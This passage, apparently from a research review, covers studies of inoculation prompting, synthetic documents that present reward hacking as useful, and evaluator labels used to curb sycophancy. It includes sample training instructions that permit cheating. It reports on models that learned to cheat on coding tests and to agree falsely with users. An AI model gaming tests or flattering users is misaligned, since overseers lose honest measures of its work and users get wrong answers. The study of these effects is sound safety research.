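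A training prompt's content can matter even if the model doesn't understand it as permission. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't excuse anything, yet it protects models quite well. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers's team says the original theory was that the instructions would keep the model obedient by agreeing with the behaviour that training reinforced. The team member now thinks the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the examples, so that training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". This would fit the surprising finding that training the model on honest code paired with requests to hack didn't significantly harm its coding.

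### The same message in documents

If believing that cheating is acceptable protects a model, it should do so even when the belief doesn't come from the prompt. In September 2026, Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents before reinforcement learning. The documents described reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests.

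The model seemed to accept the message. It described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did, kept to this view in debates, and approved more of its own hacks. It then learned to cheat in the same coding tasks, without permission in the prompt, and became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Putting permission in the prompt still reduced misalignment, although one wording worked unreliably.

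A cue would explain this pattern, because the documents didn't leave a text in the training prompt that disappeared at test time, so the model had nothing to tie its cheating to. But the model may instead have learned to say that cheating was acceptable without this affecting whatever connects cheating with other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny favour an explanation of this kind. They trained another copy of the model on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hackers with judging actions by their consequences. When this copy learned to cheat, it judged actions that way more often in its answers to ethical questions, which showed that documents can affect later learning. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one that the model already has, such as the link between cheating and malice.

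The failure is therefore evidence against the idea that stating a belief is enough, but permission may still matter if the model takes it into account as it acts. Jose and Stastny tested only one model on one set of tasks, and their documents totalled about 200 million tokens (pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with the text used in a model's original training. More documents, or documents about the specific hacks, might have worked.

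### Labels that describe the evaluator

Training can also include a description of the person or program giving the feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues give each training prompt a label describing the evaluator's faults. After training, they replace it with a label for a better evaluator. They call their two experiments intentionally small.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily flattery swayed an imaginary evaluator. A label described the evaluator, so the model could tell whether false agreement would earn more than honesty. At test time, the label described an evaluator that flattery could not sway at all, a setting that was absent from training.

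| Labels in training | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The shuffled labels put similar words in the prompt and didn't help, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. That improvement is an average over the nine training runs with correct labels. Six worked well, and the other three left the model as sycophantic as before.

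The other experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers labelled with their slant, and then gave it the new label "unbiased". The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. But it scored 82.0% before this training, so the new label may simply have triggered less of the slant it had learned to associate with the old ones. That explanation doesn't work for the addition task, where the untrained model was already sycophantic.

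Doing well under a new label suggests that the model had learned more than a list of cues. But it may not have understood evaluators, because honesty already earned more reward than flattery under the lower labels used in training, and the model could have extended that trend to 0. None of these labels gave permission for flattery, so the experiments show that a model can use a description of its feedback but don't test whether it can use permission.

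### Separating the explanations

Most of this evidence is hard to interpret because a good inoculation prompt simultaneously adds text that will later be removed, makes cheating likely, and permits it. An experiment could vary these separately by training copies of one model on the same recorded hacks, with the same reward, under instructions that differ in meaning. Recording the hacks in advance matters because a model told not to cheat would otherwise write different programs.

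If only one of the three features mattered, the instructions should lead to these amounts of misbehaviour on other tasks once they are gone:

| Instruction in training | If the cue matters | If making cheating likely matters | If permission matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheat on this test. It's allowed." | Low | Low | Low |
| "You are a dishonest assistant who breaks rules." | Low | Low | High |
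| "Cheating is allowed, but please solve the problem properly." | Low | High | Low |
| "Do not cheat on this test." | Low | High | High |
| No added instruction | High | High | High |

The researchers would first have to check how often each instruction made the untrained model cheat, since the third might not work as intended. They could reword every instruction thousands of times, as Riché and Warncke did, to make it harder for the model to rely on fixed wording. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also suggests including honest examples under neutral, unrelated and negated instructions, so that merely mentioning the subject no longer predicts cheating.

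A final test would restore the training instructions in altered form. If the model had learned to respond to permission, it should cheat when given permission in new words and stop when the old words are used to forbid cheating. If it had learned to respond to the wording itself, it might cheat even when told "Do not cheat on this test."
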